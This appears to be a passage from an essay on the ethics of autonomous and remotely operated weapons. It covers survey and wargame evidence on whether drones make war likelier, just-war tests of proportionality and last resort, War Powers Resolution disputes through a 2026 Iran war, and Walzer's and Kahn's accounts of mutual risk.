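The deterrence argument applies equally to a state that wants to take something. Cheaper fighting makes a threat to seize a province more believable, just as it does a threat to defend an ally. In Fearon's terms, if A's cost of war falls from 0.15 to 0.05 and both sides think they are equally likely to win, the smallest share A will accept rises from 0.35 to 0.45. B then loses its chance of the most favourable deals, even if there is no war. If B also buys machines and its cost falls by the same amount, the largest share it will concede drops from 0.65 to 0.55. Cheap force therefore protects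 a potential victim best when the victim or its protector has it too.

### What the public will support

Surveys can test whether voters accept war more readily when machines do the fighting, though most cover American strikes on much weaker opponents.

The best-known survey experiment is Walsh and Schulzke's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015). Early that year, they recruited more than 3,000 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one of 12 versions of a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Its purpose was to fight terrorists, restrain a hostile state that threatened oil shipments, stop mass killing, or save a government from violent overthrow. About 300 people read each version and rated the attack on a four-point scale from strong disapproval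 to strong approval. The drone stories included an explicit statement that no American personnel would be in danger.

Readers of the drone stories expected the fewest American casualties, and they supported the attack more than readers of the ground-troop stories did, whatever its purpose. Support was also higher for drones than for piloted aircraft, except when the purpose was to stop mass killing. But replacing ground troops with drones moved the average answer by only a fraction of a step on the answer scale, about as much as the difference between men and women and no more than the difference between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip a closely divided public toward war but would probably not make an unpopular war popular.

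Even that modest effect may be an overestimate. People may like drones for reasons other than soldiers' safety, and Walsh and Schulzke's later book, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, mentions greater accuracy and less risk to civilians. Participants may also infer from a president's choice of drones that the place is too dangerous for troops. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh 2020) repeats and extends the earlier design in three new experiments. McDonald and Walsh tried to prevent the inference about danger by leading participants to believe that the weather had determined whether the attack used drones or ground troops. Support was then the same for both.

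This result seriously weakens the idea that voters approve of wars because the wars are safe for their own side. Drone attacks still spared American soldiers in the new version, so a public that mainly cared about those soldiers should still have preferred them. Walsh took part in both studies, so it is harder to attribute the different results to rival camps of researchers.

Evidence from outside the United States is similar. RAND's dissertation included a survey on Russian public support for a military intervention, and robotic technology made no statistically significant difference to that support. Moral arguments changed opinion the most. This result doesn't rule out a small effect, and citizens of a country at war may be careful about what they tell a surveyor. Still, if robots had a large and reliable effect on public opinion, it should have appeared somewhere in these studies.

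American polls from 2014, when the country was debating air strikes on the Islamic State, suggest another reason why the effect is weak. Walsh and Schulzke report that far more people favoured strikes by drones and cruise missiles than strikes by piloted aircraft, but an even larger share preferred using both, presumably because they thought a combined attack would work better. People want to win as well as to avoid losses, so a government that proposes to fight with robots still has to persuade them that the robots can fight effectively.

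### What leaders and officers do

Public opinion matters less if leaders can use drones without asking the public. *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2017) compares how willing George W. Bush and Barack Obama were to take risks in the Afghanistan War between 2001 and 2013 with their use of manned and unmanned weapons. It measures each president's attitude to risk by scoring the verbs in his public statements. Bush's attitude shifted with the situation, while Obama's stayed constant.

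*How Will Trump Wage War?*, their own summary in Political Violence at a Glance, reports that the United States carried out around 50 unmanned strikes under Bush and more than 500 under Obama, whom it describes as averse to risk and therefore drawn to drones. This is the strongest sign that leaders use force more readily when none of their own people can die, but it is limited. Armed drones were new when Bush took office and far more plentiful when Obama did, and two presidents are a small sample. The study also concerns the choice between weapons in a conflict already under way. Some of the strikes under Obama must have replaced raids by piloted aircraft or soldiers, though others may have been attacks that no president would have ordered if a pilot had to fly them.

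The likelihood of war depends both on how often small clashes start and on whether they escalate. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist who has served as an air force officer, studied escalation with wargames. His *Wargame of Drones* (2022) reports seven games with 28 participants who had military experience. Each team of three to five had half an hour to plan a response for an American commander after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. Three learned that it was a small crewed plane and that all four people on board were dead. The scenario was otherwise identical.

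All three teams whose crew had died recommended a military strike on Katunia, and none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams proposed responses such as a diplomatic protest, a show of force in the air, or fighter escorts for later flights. Some joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Among the teams with a dead crew, an army colonel said that the gloves were off, and two teams also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

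Seven games is a very small sample, but Lin-Greenberg assigned people to teams at random. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that chose to strike were exactly the three whose aircrew had died. He also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario, offering five responses that ranged from no action to an air strike on the missile site. On average, they wanted a milder response when the aircraft was a drone. This held even in comparison with versions where the pilot was captured or rescued, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

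Real incidents fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The United States likewise held back from an air strike after Iran shot down one of its Global Hawk drones in 2019.

Lin-Greenberg concedes that this restraint may not last, because repeated losses could provoke a harsher response, particularly from a state with few drones to spare. A war between machines would consist of repeated losses. His participants were also military people, and politicians might worry more about looking weak on television. Another possibility is that governments show restraint over drones only because they send them on unimportant missions. Lin-Greenberg answers that drones also fly where the stakes are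 high, such as China's over disputed seas and the United States' over the Baltic region. In another wargame, he found that restraint may encourage attacks, because leaders who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones.

Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book *The Remote Revolution* argues that drones tempt leaders to use force more often, but that drone operations are less likely than crewed ones to grow into wider wars. The Center for International Policy's review of the book, *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, quotes its phrase "more but milder conflicts". Lin-Greenberg calls the first effect a moral hazard, in which leaders take more risks because mistakes will have less serious consequences for them. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, a report on the book, gives a recent example of both effects. In 2025 Russia repeatedly flew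 drones into NATO countries, which typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down. Drones made more incursions and drew more fire than jets, but neither kind of incursion led to wider fighting.

Whether drones lead to more wars depends on how many crises turn violent and what share of those become wars, and nobody knows either number. Suppose that ten crises a decade turn violent and one in ten of those becomes a war, for an average of one war per decade. If drones tripled the violent crises to 30 but only one in 50 became a war, the average would fall to 0.6. With 60 violent crises and the same one-in-50 rate, it would be 1.2. Lin-Greenberg warns that his book does not show that drones prevent war, and that a state could still use them against a target that brings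 a massive response. Azerbaijan relied heavily on drones in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, which killed thousands of people.

### Fewer deaths per war, more wars

The moral case for machine combat depends on total deaths, and so on both how deadly wars are and how many are fought. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, a paper addressed to machine-learning researchers, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) grant the assumption most favorable to machine combat, that autonomous weapons will harm no more civilians than soldiers do. They worry that lower losses in each conflict can still lead to more deaths overall if they make conflicts common.

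Suppose that a typical war kills 10,000 people, and that the same war fought mostly by machines would kill 2,000. Switching to machines would then leave total deaths unchanged if wars became five times as frequent, and raise them by a fifth if wars became six times as frequent.

That is a large margin, and nothing in the surveys suggests that governments would start enough extra wars to exceed it. A shift about as large as the difference in opinion between men and women could change a few close decisions, but it would not multiply the number of wars by five. The tenfold rise in American drone strikes from Bush to Obama is more troubling, but a strike is far smaller than a war, and not all of those strikes added to the total use of force.

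However, the margin depends heavily on the 2,000 figure, which is also an assumption. If machines cut deaths just from 10,000 to 8,000, wars would have to become only a quarter more frequent to cancel the benefit, and a modest political change could cause that. Ukraine has fought with millions of drones, and the war there has still killed enormous numbers of people. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) doubts on theoretical grounds that replacing soldiers with machines will eliminate the human toll of conflict.

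The average can also hide rare disasters. Suppose that 49 machine wars in 50 kill 2,000 people each and the fiftieth grows into a war that kills 500,000. The average is then nearly 12,000 deaths per war, which is more than in the ordinary war, so total deaths would rise even if wars became no more frequent. Ordinary wars can grow too, and Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that clashes between machines would grow less often. The comparison therefore depends on the small chance of a very large war, for which there is the least evidence. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think this risk is real between major powers, which might enter a low-intensity conflict of machines more readily and then fail to contain it. They expect a different problem when the opponent is a much weaker country, because an invader that loses no soldiers faces less opposition at home. The weaker side, unable to hurt the invader's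 army, may turn to terrorism and attacks on civilians elsewhere. Those deaths belong in the total, although a count of battlefield losses would miss them.

Deterrence should also be counted, as an offsetting benefit. If cheap defensive machines persuade an aggressor not to start a war that would have killed 10,000 people, a count of actual wars won't include the lives saved. Walsh and Schulzke note that a lower threshold for using force might also make it easier to stop a massacre. Some of the extra wars might therefore be ones that governments ought to fight, but if an intervention killed 2,000 people to save 50,000, a table of war deaths would include only the 2,000.

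More seriously, a count of deaths leaves out what the wars are for. Suppose that a state with a large robot army demands a province of a million people from a neighbour that has no robots, and the neighbour gives it up the same day. Nobody dies, so by deaths alone this is a perfect result, and a count of wars would not even include it. But a million people now live under a government that took them by threat and may later imprison, expel or kill them. If the neighbour had fought and lost 2,000 people before driving the invader out, that outcome would rank below surrender. Measured only by deaths, the safest world is one in which every weaker state gives in at once, and cheap machines could bring such a world closer by making conquest easy to threaten.

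## Proportionality, last resort and authority when the losses are machines

The *ad bellum* tests of proportionality, last resort and legitimate authority depend on more than a war's death toll. Machines that spare soldiers' lives make proportionality and last resort easier to satisfy, sometimes justifiably. U.S. officials have also cited the safety of their own forces as a reason Congress need not vote.

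### Which goods and harms count

In *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), Thomas Hurka argues that a test of proportionality should weigh a war's harms against only the goods contained in its just causes, such as driving out an invader, and not against every good the war will cause. A war might also lift the world out of a recession, speed up research on a useful technology, or please soldiers who are tired of training, but none of this can justify killing people.

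Some aims count only once a state already has sufficient reason to fight. Iraq's weapons alone did not give anyone the right to attack it. But after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, disarming it and deterring other aggressors became legitimate aims, and Hurka counts their benefits in the war's favour.

Harms of every kind count in judging whether a war is proportionate, including economic damage and the pain of the soldiers who fight, so a state must count its own losses. *Proportionality and combat trauma* (2024) argues that it must also count the psychological injuries of its own soldiers, which earlier philosophers had left out. Remote operation does not remove this harm. Brunstetter and Braun (2011), in *The Implications of Drones on the Just War Tradition*, cite reports that drone operators suffer stress similar to that of soldiers on the battlefield. Shooting down an uncrewed aircraft is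 presumably less distressing for an operator than watching a person die.

It is less clear how much harm to enemy soldiers should count. Hurka thinks that once a war has begun, a side may kill almost any number of them to save one of its own soldiers. The limits on starting a war are tighter, and he doubts that a state may start one that will kill enemy soldiers merely to save one or two of its civilians. Some philosophers hold that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause are liable to attack, meaning that attacking them does not wrong them, because of something they have done. On this view, harm to them does not count unless it exceeds what they are liable to suffer. Harm to soldiers on the just side counts in full, because they have done nothing to make themselves liable.

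### A worked example

Suppose a state is deciding whether to drive out an invader, and the expected good of doing so is 100 in arbitrary units. The table compares three versions of the war.

| Who fights | Harm to own soldiers | Harm to enemy soldiers | Harm to civilians | Total harm | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers on both sides | 40 | 30 | 50 | 120 | No |
| Machines on both sides | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Yes |
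| Machines on both sides, with more civilian harm | 0 | 0 | 110 | 110 | No |

Replacing both armies with machines turns a war that would have been wrong into one that passes the test. This is a moral gain because it prevents 70 units of death and injury. But if civilian harm rises to 110, the war fails the test again, even though it does less total harm than the war between soldiers. Civilian harm might rise if machines prolong the war, since neither side runs short of recruits, or if attackers target the factories and power stations that keep the machines running.

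The machines cost money that could have helped people, and Hurka counts economic harms. If this economic harm came to 20, the machine war with civilian harm of 50 would still be proportionate, with a total harm of 70, but one with civilian harm of 85 would not, with a total of 105.

The example also assumes that harm to enemy soldiers counts in full. If the state may count that harm at less than a third of its value, the total for the war between soldiers falls below 100, and that war was already proportionate without robots.

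Hurka finds no argument that decides whether a state must fully count the harms that result from the enemy's own wrongful choices or only a fraction of them. Suppose 40 of the 110 units of civilian harm arise because the enemy hides its machines in towns. If the state may count those 40 units at half their value, the total falls to 90 and the war passes the proportionality test. Hurka finds it very hard to accept that such harms count for nothing. If they did, a state with a just cause could ignore every evil that resulted from an aggressor's resistance, because that resistance is always wrongful.

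The good of 100 is an expected value, so it includes the chance of failure. For example, it could be a good worth 125 with an 80 percent chance of success. If machines are worse than infantry at taking and holding ground, and the chance of success drops to 40 percent, the expected good is only 50. That equals the harm of the machine war, which looked comfortably justified when the expected good was 100. The invader has no just cause, so its relevant good is zero, and saving soldiers' lives cannot raise it.

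No real government has figures like these. Hurka thinks that people can weigh self-government against death only by direct intuition, which gives clear answers only in some cases. Defending a large democracy in a conventional war is normally proportionate. Defending Czechoslovakia against the Soviet invasion of 1968 would have been disproportionate because of the risk of nuclear war.

### The objection that machines make war too easy to justify

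Critics argue that if machines reduce the losses in war, more wars will look proportionate and governments will fight more of them. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, reply that this objection misuses the principle of proportionality. The UK Ministry of Defence sponsored their research, but they stress that rejecting the objection does not make autonomous weapons acceptable.

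Blanchard and Taddeo point out that proportionality is already difficult to judge. A government must predict a war whose course nobody can foresee, and compare things with no common measure, such as the lives that a precise weapon saves and the affront to human dignity if an algorithm decides whom to kill. The objection requires an even harder estimate of how machines would affect a series of future wars, each of which influences the next. The Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke made a similar argument when he said that the kindest war was a quick one. Walzer replied that no general rule links less restrained fighting with shorter wars, and Blanchard and Taddeo find no such rule for machines.

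This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including that machine wars will kill fewer people. But Hurka considers it a fallacy to conclude that people cannot judge something at all because they cannot measure it exactly, and a government deciding whether to fight has to make some estimate.

Blanchard and Taddeo also accuse both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons of confusing proportionality with precision. Precision is a property of a weapon, while proportionality depends on what a war is for and everything it destroys. A war for a trivial aim is disproportionate however accurate its missiles are. But they go too far in calling precision irrelevant to *ad bellum* proportionality. An accurate weapon in careful hands lowers the expected harm to civilians, and in the worked example civilian harm alone decides whether the machine war is proportionate.

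Finally, they argue that new weapons change what war is, so nobody can compare the number of wars before and after autonomous weapons. They answer the fear of a rush to war by asking "rush to what?" They have a point, since two robot fleets sinking each other in an empty sea would be a strange kind of war. But we can still compare how many people are killed in each period.

Another weakness of the objection is that some of the extra wars might be just, so more wars are bad mainly when governments misjudge them. But a government that spares its own soldiers avoids the losses it is likely to notice first, so it has less reason to check its estimate of the other losses.

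Heather Roff argued in 2015 that even a defensive war is disproportionate if the defender plans to fight it with autonomous weapons. Phillips (2021) summarises and answers the argument in *The Automation of Authority*. Roff expects such weapons to cause resentment that makes peace harder to reach, and to start an arms race, so that later harms outweigh the good of the defence. Phillips replies that every lopsided war causes resentment, and that a state that goes to war only as a last resort will not fight more often merely because it can. Phillips also expects little abuse, because the states able to build such weapons are large, stable democracies with plenty of oversight. Russia, whose attack drones have become more autonomous, is a counterexample, and the American record on war powers casts doubt on the oversight.

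### Wars that states ought to fight

Risking machines instead of soldiers also makes just wars easier to fight. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered between 500,000 and 800,000 civilians in about 100 days, and no outside power stopped them. Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, blames this inaction on the deaths of nineteen American servicemen in Somalia a year earlier, which had destroyed the political will for another mission. Bill Clinton, then president, later estimated that intervention could have saved about 300,000 people. Sending machines would not need the same political will, so Wood expects the extra wars they make possible to be almost entirely humanitarian interventions.

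Wood is optimistic about this because the prospect of losing soldiers is not what prevents most unjust wars. The United States could bomb almost any Caribbean country into surrender without losing anyone, but it does not. Russia has lost huge numbers of soldiers in Ukraine and kept fighting. Wood adds that anyone who opposes weapons because they make war less bloody should also oppose body armour and field hospitals.

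The two examples are extremes and leave out undecided governments. Russia kept fighting despite heavy losses in a war its leaders had already begun, but that does not show that the prospect of losses never deters anyone. Wood himself cites evidence that Russia invaded partly because it expected Ukraine's government to collapse quickly.

Rwanda is also a difficult case for machines. An intervening force would have had to tell killers from victims, open safe corridors and guard them. Soldiers could have done this, but today's ground robots probably could not, since they cannot clear a building as infantry can.

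Machines may help more in national defence. The philosophers Richard Norman and David Rodin argue that a state may not kill to resist an invader who wants only to replace its government and will spare everyone who submits. Such an invader threatens people's right to govern themselves, and a citizen may not kill someone merely for trying to stop them from voting. Hurka replies that an invasion violates the rights of millions of people for years, carries a threat to kill anyone who resists, and intrudes on a national home, and he thinks these features together justify killing. If machines could hold off the invader's machines, the defender might not have to kill anybody, and so might not need to settle this dispute. It also might not need to decide how much killing would be justified to defend a small, sparsely inhabited territory such as the Falkland Islands, which Hurka finds hard to say.

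### Last resort as a comparison

For Hurka, last resort requires a government to compare the good and harm it expects from war with those it expects from each alternative, including the danger that an alternative will fail and make a later war bloodier. It may fight only if war offers the best balance of good over harm.

In the worked example, the war between soldiers scores −20 (a good of 100 minus a harm of 120), and the machine war, with a civilian harm of 50, scores 50. Suppose that negotiations would recover most of the territory, for a good of 60, with a harm of 5, perhaps because the concessions would encourage other aggressors. Negotiations then score 55, so the machine war is proportionate but is not a last resort. If better machines cut civilian harm from 50 to 40, the war scores 60 and passes the last-resort test. Making war less harmful can therefore make it the last resort sooner,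 even for a government that weighs its options honestly.

Critics fear that governments with robots will not honestly consider other means before going to war. Sharkey thinks the prospect of body bags coming home inhibits leaders more than the total number of dead. The philosopher Peter Asaro worries that robots will help leaders take an unwilling nation into war. Blanchard and Taddeo answer that leaders have the same duty under the principle of last resort whatever weapons they own. If a government fights before it has properly considered other means, its war is unjust and the government is at fault. Whether leaders obey the principle is an empirical question.

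This defends the principle but doesn't answer the worry about what governments would do. A leader who counts only the deaths of the country's own soldiers will score the machine war at 100. No settlement that concedes anything can match that, so the leader will never see a reason to negotiate. Surveys suggest that the public is less easily swayed than Asaro fears, but leaders can often act without asking the public.

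Blanchard and Taddeo accept that technology can distort judgements about last resort. They argue that during the 1990s, Western confidence that technology could make casualties negligible turned into a belief that casualties ought to be negligible. In the 1999 war over Kosovo, NATO bombed Yugoslavia from high altitude to protect its pilots, and critics held that the war had not been a last resort.

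### Force short of war

A government can also avoid the question of last resort by denying that its use of force is a war. Walzer distinguishes full-scale war from measures short of war, such as sanctions, no-fly zones and pinpoint strikes, which are less likely to be catastrophic. He calls the ethics of these measures *jus ad vim*, the justice of force. Brunstetter and Braun apply the distinction to American drone strikes, whose number in Pakistan rose from about 33 in 2008 to 118 in 2010.

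They see a benefit in drones, because a government that can kill a terrorist leader from the air has less need to invade the country where that leader is hiding. Drones can therefore postpone the point at which a large war becomes the last resort. But officials may decide that a drone strike is so far below war that last resort does not apply to it. They might then skip steps that should come first, such as arrest or further surveillance, and killing would become the standard response.

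Walzer thinks the rules for killing militants depend on the place. Forces may kill correctly identified militants in a war zone, but in a country at peace they must try every way of bringing suspects to justice without killing them. In places between the two, such as regions a government no longer controls, they may kill only after other means, including arrest, have failed. Mark Totten, in a book on first strikes, would allow force earlier against terrorists, because they are harder to deter than states and waiting for an imminent attack may leave it too late. Even on Totten's view, somebody must ask whether an arrest was reasonable in the particular case.

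Judging strikes one at a time also hides how the risk accumulates. The strikes in Pakistan and Yemen relied on the tacit consent of those governments, and Brunstetter and Braun warn that a government that withdrew its consent could treat further strikes as acts of war. If each strike independently had a 1 percent chance of setting off a wider war, an official approving any one of them would consider only that 1 percent, but a hundred strikes would carry a 63 percent chance.

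Drone campaigns of this kind are one-sided and aimed at people, and researchers disagree about how many civilians they have killed. A strike that destroyed only an unmanned radar post or a depot full of robots would be more tempting to describe as less than war. That description might even be right for a single strike, but a state that lost a hundred such depots would probably call the attacks war.

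Wood sees an advantage for autonomous weapons in force short of war. NATO countries have armed Ukraine but not sent troops, because they fear a war with Russia. Wood argues that advanced autonomous weapons would let them help Ukraine nearly as much as troops would, with a much lower risk of escalation. Ukraine is already under attack, so for it the question of last resort is largely settled. The argument is weaker if the donor's own staff choose the targets from abroad, because the donor is then taking part in the fighting.

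### The 60-day limit and the meaning of "hostilities"

In the United States, whether a use of force counts as war affects who may authorise it. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Under the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed in 1973 over President Richard Nixon's veto, a president who sends forces into "hostilities" without congressional approval must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then withdraw the forces within 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation.

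The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities." Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, by a former State Department official, traces the word's history. According to the House committee's report, the drafters preferred "hostilities" to "armed conflict" because it was somewhat broader and could cover a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. In 1975 the State Department gave Congress a narrower definition that required American units to be actively exchanging fire with hostile ones.

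The dispute became serious in 2011, when the United States took part in NATO's air campaign in Libya. As the 60 days ran out, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities, for four reasons:

- American forces had a limited mission, mainly in support of NATO.
- They faced little danger, partly because there were no American ground troops.
- The absence of ground troops also made escalation unlikely.
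- The United States was using limited means, namely attacks on air defences and some strikes by Predator drones.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, disagreed. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved, with bipartisan support, a text describing the operations as hostilities, with a specific mention of strikes by unmanned aircraft. The Republican Speaker of the House, John Boehner, told President Obama that continuing without authorisation would violate the law.

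In 2025 the Trump administration made a simpler argument about its attacks on boats it accused of carrying drugs. The strikes began in the Caribbean on 2 September and later extended to the Pacific. By 2 November American forces had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people, and the 60 days ended the next day. A senior official told reporters that the law applied to putting American service members in harm's way, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* (2025). The official said the strikes were not hostilities because they came largely from drones launched from ships, and the boats' crews were too far away to endanger any American. The lack of danger had been one of four factors in the Libya case, but this argument relied on it almost entirely.

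The Just Security article offers several counterarguments. Presidents of both parties had reported strikes with little risk to American forces as hostilities, including missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 and on Syria in 2017 and 2018, during Trump's first term. The administration had also told Congress that it was in an armed conflict with the drug cartels, which is hard to reconcile with denying that there were hostilities, because Congress chose "hostilities" as the broader term. The article adds that Congress passed the law partly in response to Nixon's bombing of Cambodia and cannot have meant to exclude air strikes. That point is less decisive than the missile strikes, because the enemy could have shot down the crewed bombers over Cambodia.

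The underlying disagreement is about the purpose of the vote in Congress. If the vote is meant to stop a president from risking American lives without Congress's approval, the administration has a reasonable argument, because the drones put few American lives at risk. But war also kills foreigners in the country's name and invites retaliation against its citizens, and the drafters wanted to restore Congress's authority over war itself. The administration's reading would let a president fight an entire war with machines for years without a vote, whatever the harm to people on the other side. Under the House committee's reading, even a tense stand-off between two robot fleets could start the 60-day clock.

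The definition of "hostilities" also affects Congress's power to stop a war once it has begun. Members can use fast procedures to force a vote on withdrawing forces from "hostilities", so a narrow definition could weaken those procedures. The Just Security writer wants Congress to define the term in law.

### The Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested the 60-day limit in a conflict where the enemy returned fire. President Trump notified Congress on 2 March, and the 60 days ended on 1 May, as CBS News reported. That day he told Congress in a letter that the hostilities had "terminated". As Lawfare explains, he based this on the claim that American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on 7 April. He also made clear in the letter that the war might be far from over, according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for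 Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026). He told reporters that the law's requirements were unconstitutional, and the administration planned to restart the 60-day count if fighting resumed, as Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* reports.

Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* rejects the claim that a ceasefire stopped the resolution's time limit from running. Senator Mark Kelly's *Letter to OLC* (2026), sent to the Office of Legal Counsel in June, argues that the American naval blockade of Iran itself counted as hostilities and that both sides kept using lethal force during the ceasefire.

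On 23 June the Senate voted 50 to 48 for a resolution to stop the war, its first success in ten attempts, according to ABC13 Houston's *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026). The House had already passed the measure, but it was symbolic, and the White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

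The ceasefire collapsed in July, and the president formally told Congress that military action had restarted (CBS News, *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*). Senators from both parties then questioned whether the administration was evading the law by starting a new 60-day count (IANS, *Trump's Iran war authority faces scrutiny*, 2026). Even the new count would have run out by about 20 September. Four days later, the Senate was preparing to vote again, and more Republicans were breaking with the president (PBS News, *Senate to vote on war powers resolution to halt military action*, 2026).

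Presidents do not need machines to get around the 60-day limit, since in May the administration relied on the ceasefire rather than the safety of American forces. Machines would give them an additional argument. Politicians can also turn against a war for reasons other than soldiers' deaths. PBS News links the September vote to petrol prices during an election campaign, and a war between machines could disrupt oil supplies just as badly.

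Autonomous weapons would also make it harder to identify who decided to fight. Phillips doubts that autonomous weapons deployed in peacetime can meet the test of legitimate authority if they detect a threat and begin fighting without any human decision. A legislature could approve the deployment in advance and set limits on it, but it would be voting on a general rule, without knowing which enemy the weapons would fight or why.

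### The Global Hawk that Iran shot down

The absence of human casualties can also count against using force. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large unmanned surveillance aircraft, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the aircraft had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump prepared to strike three Iranian sites and then called off the attack. He said afterwards that the strikes would have killed about 150 people, and that this was not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone.

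The decision fits Hurka's account. A strike might have deterred Iran from shooting down more aircraft, but deterrence counts only when a state already has a sufficient just cause, and it is doubtful that the loss of one uncrewed aircraft provides one. Roff similarly argues against defending a country with autonomous weapons on the ground that destroying machines is little more than property damage and cannot justify killing people in return. Phillips replies that a state attacked in this way may also be defending its territory. Both points can be right in different cases. The loss of a Global Hawk did not expose the United States to invasion. But if an aggressor destroyed the robots guarding a border so that its army could cross, the defender's claim would rest on protecting the land and people behind the border, not on the value of the robots.

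In 2019 the president took Iranian lives into account. Six years later, under the same president, the legal argument for the boat strikes depended only on whether Americans were in danger, so under it the 65 people killed did not affect whether Congress should vote. Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that military officers commonly show restraint over lost drones, but no rule required it in 2019. By the president's account, he called off the strike ten minutes before it was due. The War Powers Resolution would not have prevented the attack, because a president who uses force for one night has to report to Congress but does not reach the sixty-day limit.

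## Mutual risk and the permission to kill

In the dispute over the Caribbean boat strikes, the Trump administration treated the safety of American forces as a reason for less scrutiny. By contrast, Paul Kahn holds that soldiers may kill one another only because they share the risk, so an army that moves out of its enemy's reach loses the soldier's ordinary right to kill. Whether he is right depends on why soldiers may kill each other at all, since the same act in peacetime is murder.

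### Walzer's equal right to kill

Walzer's answer, in *The Moral Reality of War*, the opening part of *Just and Unjust Wars*, begins with how soldiers see each other. An enemy soldier may be fighting in a criminal war, but he seldom chose it. His government conscripted him or convinced him that his country needed him, and he may be barely an adult. In soldiers' letters and memoirs, Walzer repeatedly finds the thought that the men opposite are "poor sods, just like me". From this he derives the moral equality of combatants. Soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill one another, and the same duty to spare prisoners, the wounded and civilians, whichever side is in the right.

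Walzer tests the idea on Erwin Rommel, one of Hitler's generals. In October 1942 Hitler ordered German forces to kill at once any enemy soldier they found behind their lines, and Rommel burned the order. Nearly everyone who writes about Rommel praises him for it. That praise would be odd if every killing by a German soldier was already murder, as the chief British prosecutor at Nuremberg argued, because Rommel would resemble a man who breaks into a house and kills only some of the family. Walzer concludes that leaders are responsible for starting a war and soldiers for how they fight it.

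Shared misfortune explains why the two sides are equals, but not why either may kill. Walzer's explanation, as the philosopher Seth Lazar describes it in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, is that people lose the protection of their right to life when they become a threat to the lives of others. Soldiers as a class pose such a threat, so an enemy may kill them even while they sleep.

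The permission to kill in war does not require a fair fight. Robert Graves, who fought in the First World War, once decided not to shoot an enemy soldier who was taking a bath. *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) recounts that Walzer sympathises with Graves but does not think the rules of war demanded such mercy. Yvonne Chiu, a scholar at the US Naval War College, goes further and argues that reluctant marksmen like Graves make a category mistake, because war does not have to offer both sides an equal chance.

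Walzer also distinguishes rules about how soldiers may kill from rules about whom they may kill. Some peoples have fought with unfeathered arrows, which often miss. A warrior who uses feathered arrows breaks a good rule, but the man he hits was a permissible target anyway. Remotely operated weapons seem to be like feathered arrows in that using them doesn't change who may be killed. Walzer (2016) more or less says this in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, which applies the same criteria to a drone as to a sniper's rifle. He worries about the temptation to relax those criteria when killing is so easy. The best-known philosopher of moral equality therefore doesn't think that the permission to kill lapses when the killer is safe.

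### Kahn's paradox of riskless warfare

Kahn's 2002 essay on what he called the paradox of riskless warfare starts from the same soldiers and ends somewhere else. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An enemy soldier has usually done nothing to deserve death, so personal guilt cannot be what makes killing him permissible.
2. Soldiers on the unjust side have the permission too, so the justice of the cause cannot be the reason either.
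3. What remains is self-defence. Each soldier may kill because the other may kill him, and mutual risk is what licenses them both.
4. A state rightly tries to protect its soldiers, and a state with much better technology may succeed so well that the enemy can no longer hurt them.
5. Its soldiers then no longer kill in self-defence, and their licence lapses.
6. The state may still use force, but only on the terms that bind the police.

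The paradox is in steps 4 and 5, where a state weakens its claim to kill by succeeding at something it ought to do.

Simpson (2015) explains in *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry* that the rules for killing are much stricter in policing than in war. An air force may bomb an enemy outpost whose soldiers pose no immediate threat, but police may not bomb a building even if they know that everyone inside is planning a killing spree. They must pursue particular people for their past actions, try to arrest them, and kill only to stop an imminent threat to life.

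Step 3 needs some care, because armies have always looked for unfair advantages. Kaempf, in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, accepts that two armies have hardly ever been equally exposed, but argues that over the war as a whole each side must be able to hurt the other's forces to some serious degree. Kaempf thinks the United States has deliberately moved beyond this condition since its defeat in Vietnam. Between October 2001 and the end of March 2002, while it overthrew the Taliban, it lost 40 soldiers in Afghanistan, only eight of them in combat. In the invasion of Iraq, from 19 March to 1 May 2003, it lost 139, of whom 31 died in combat.

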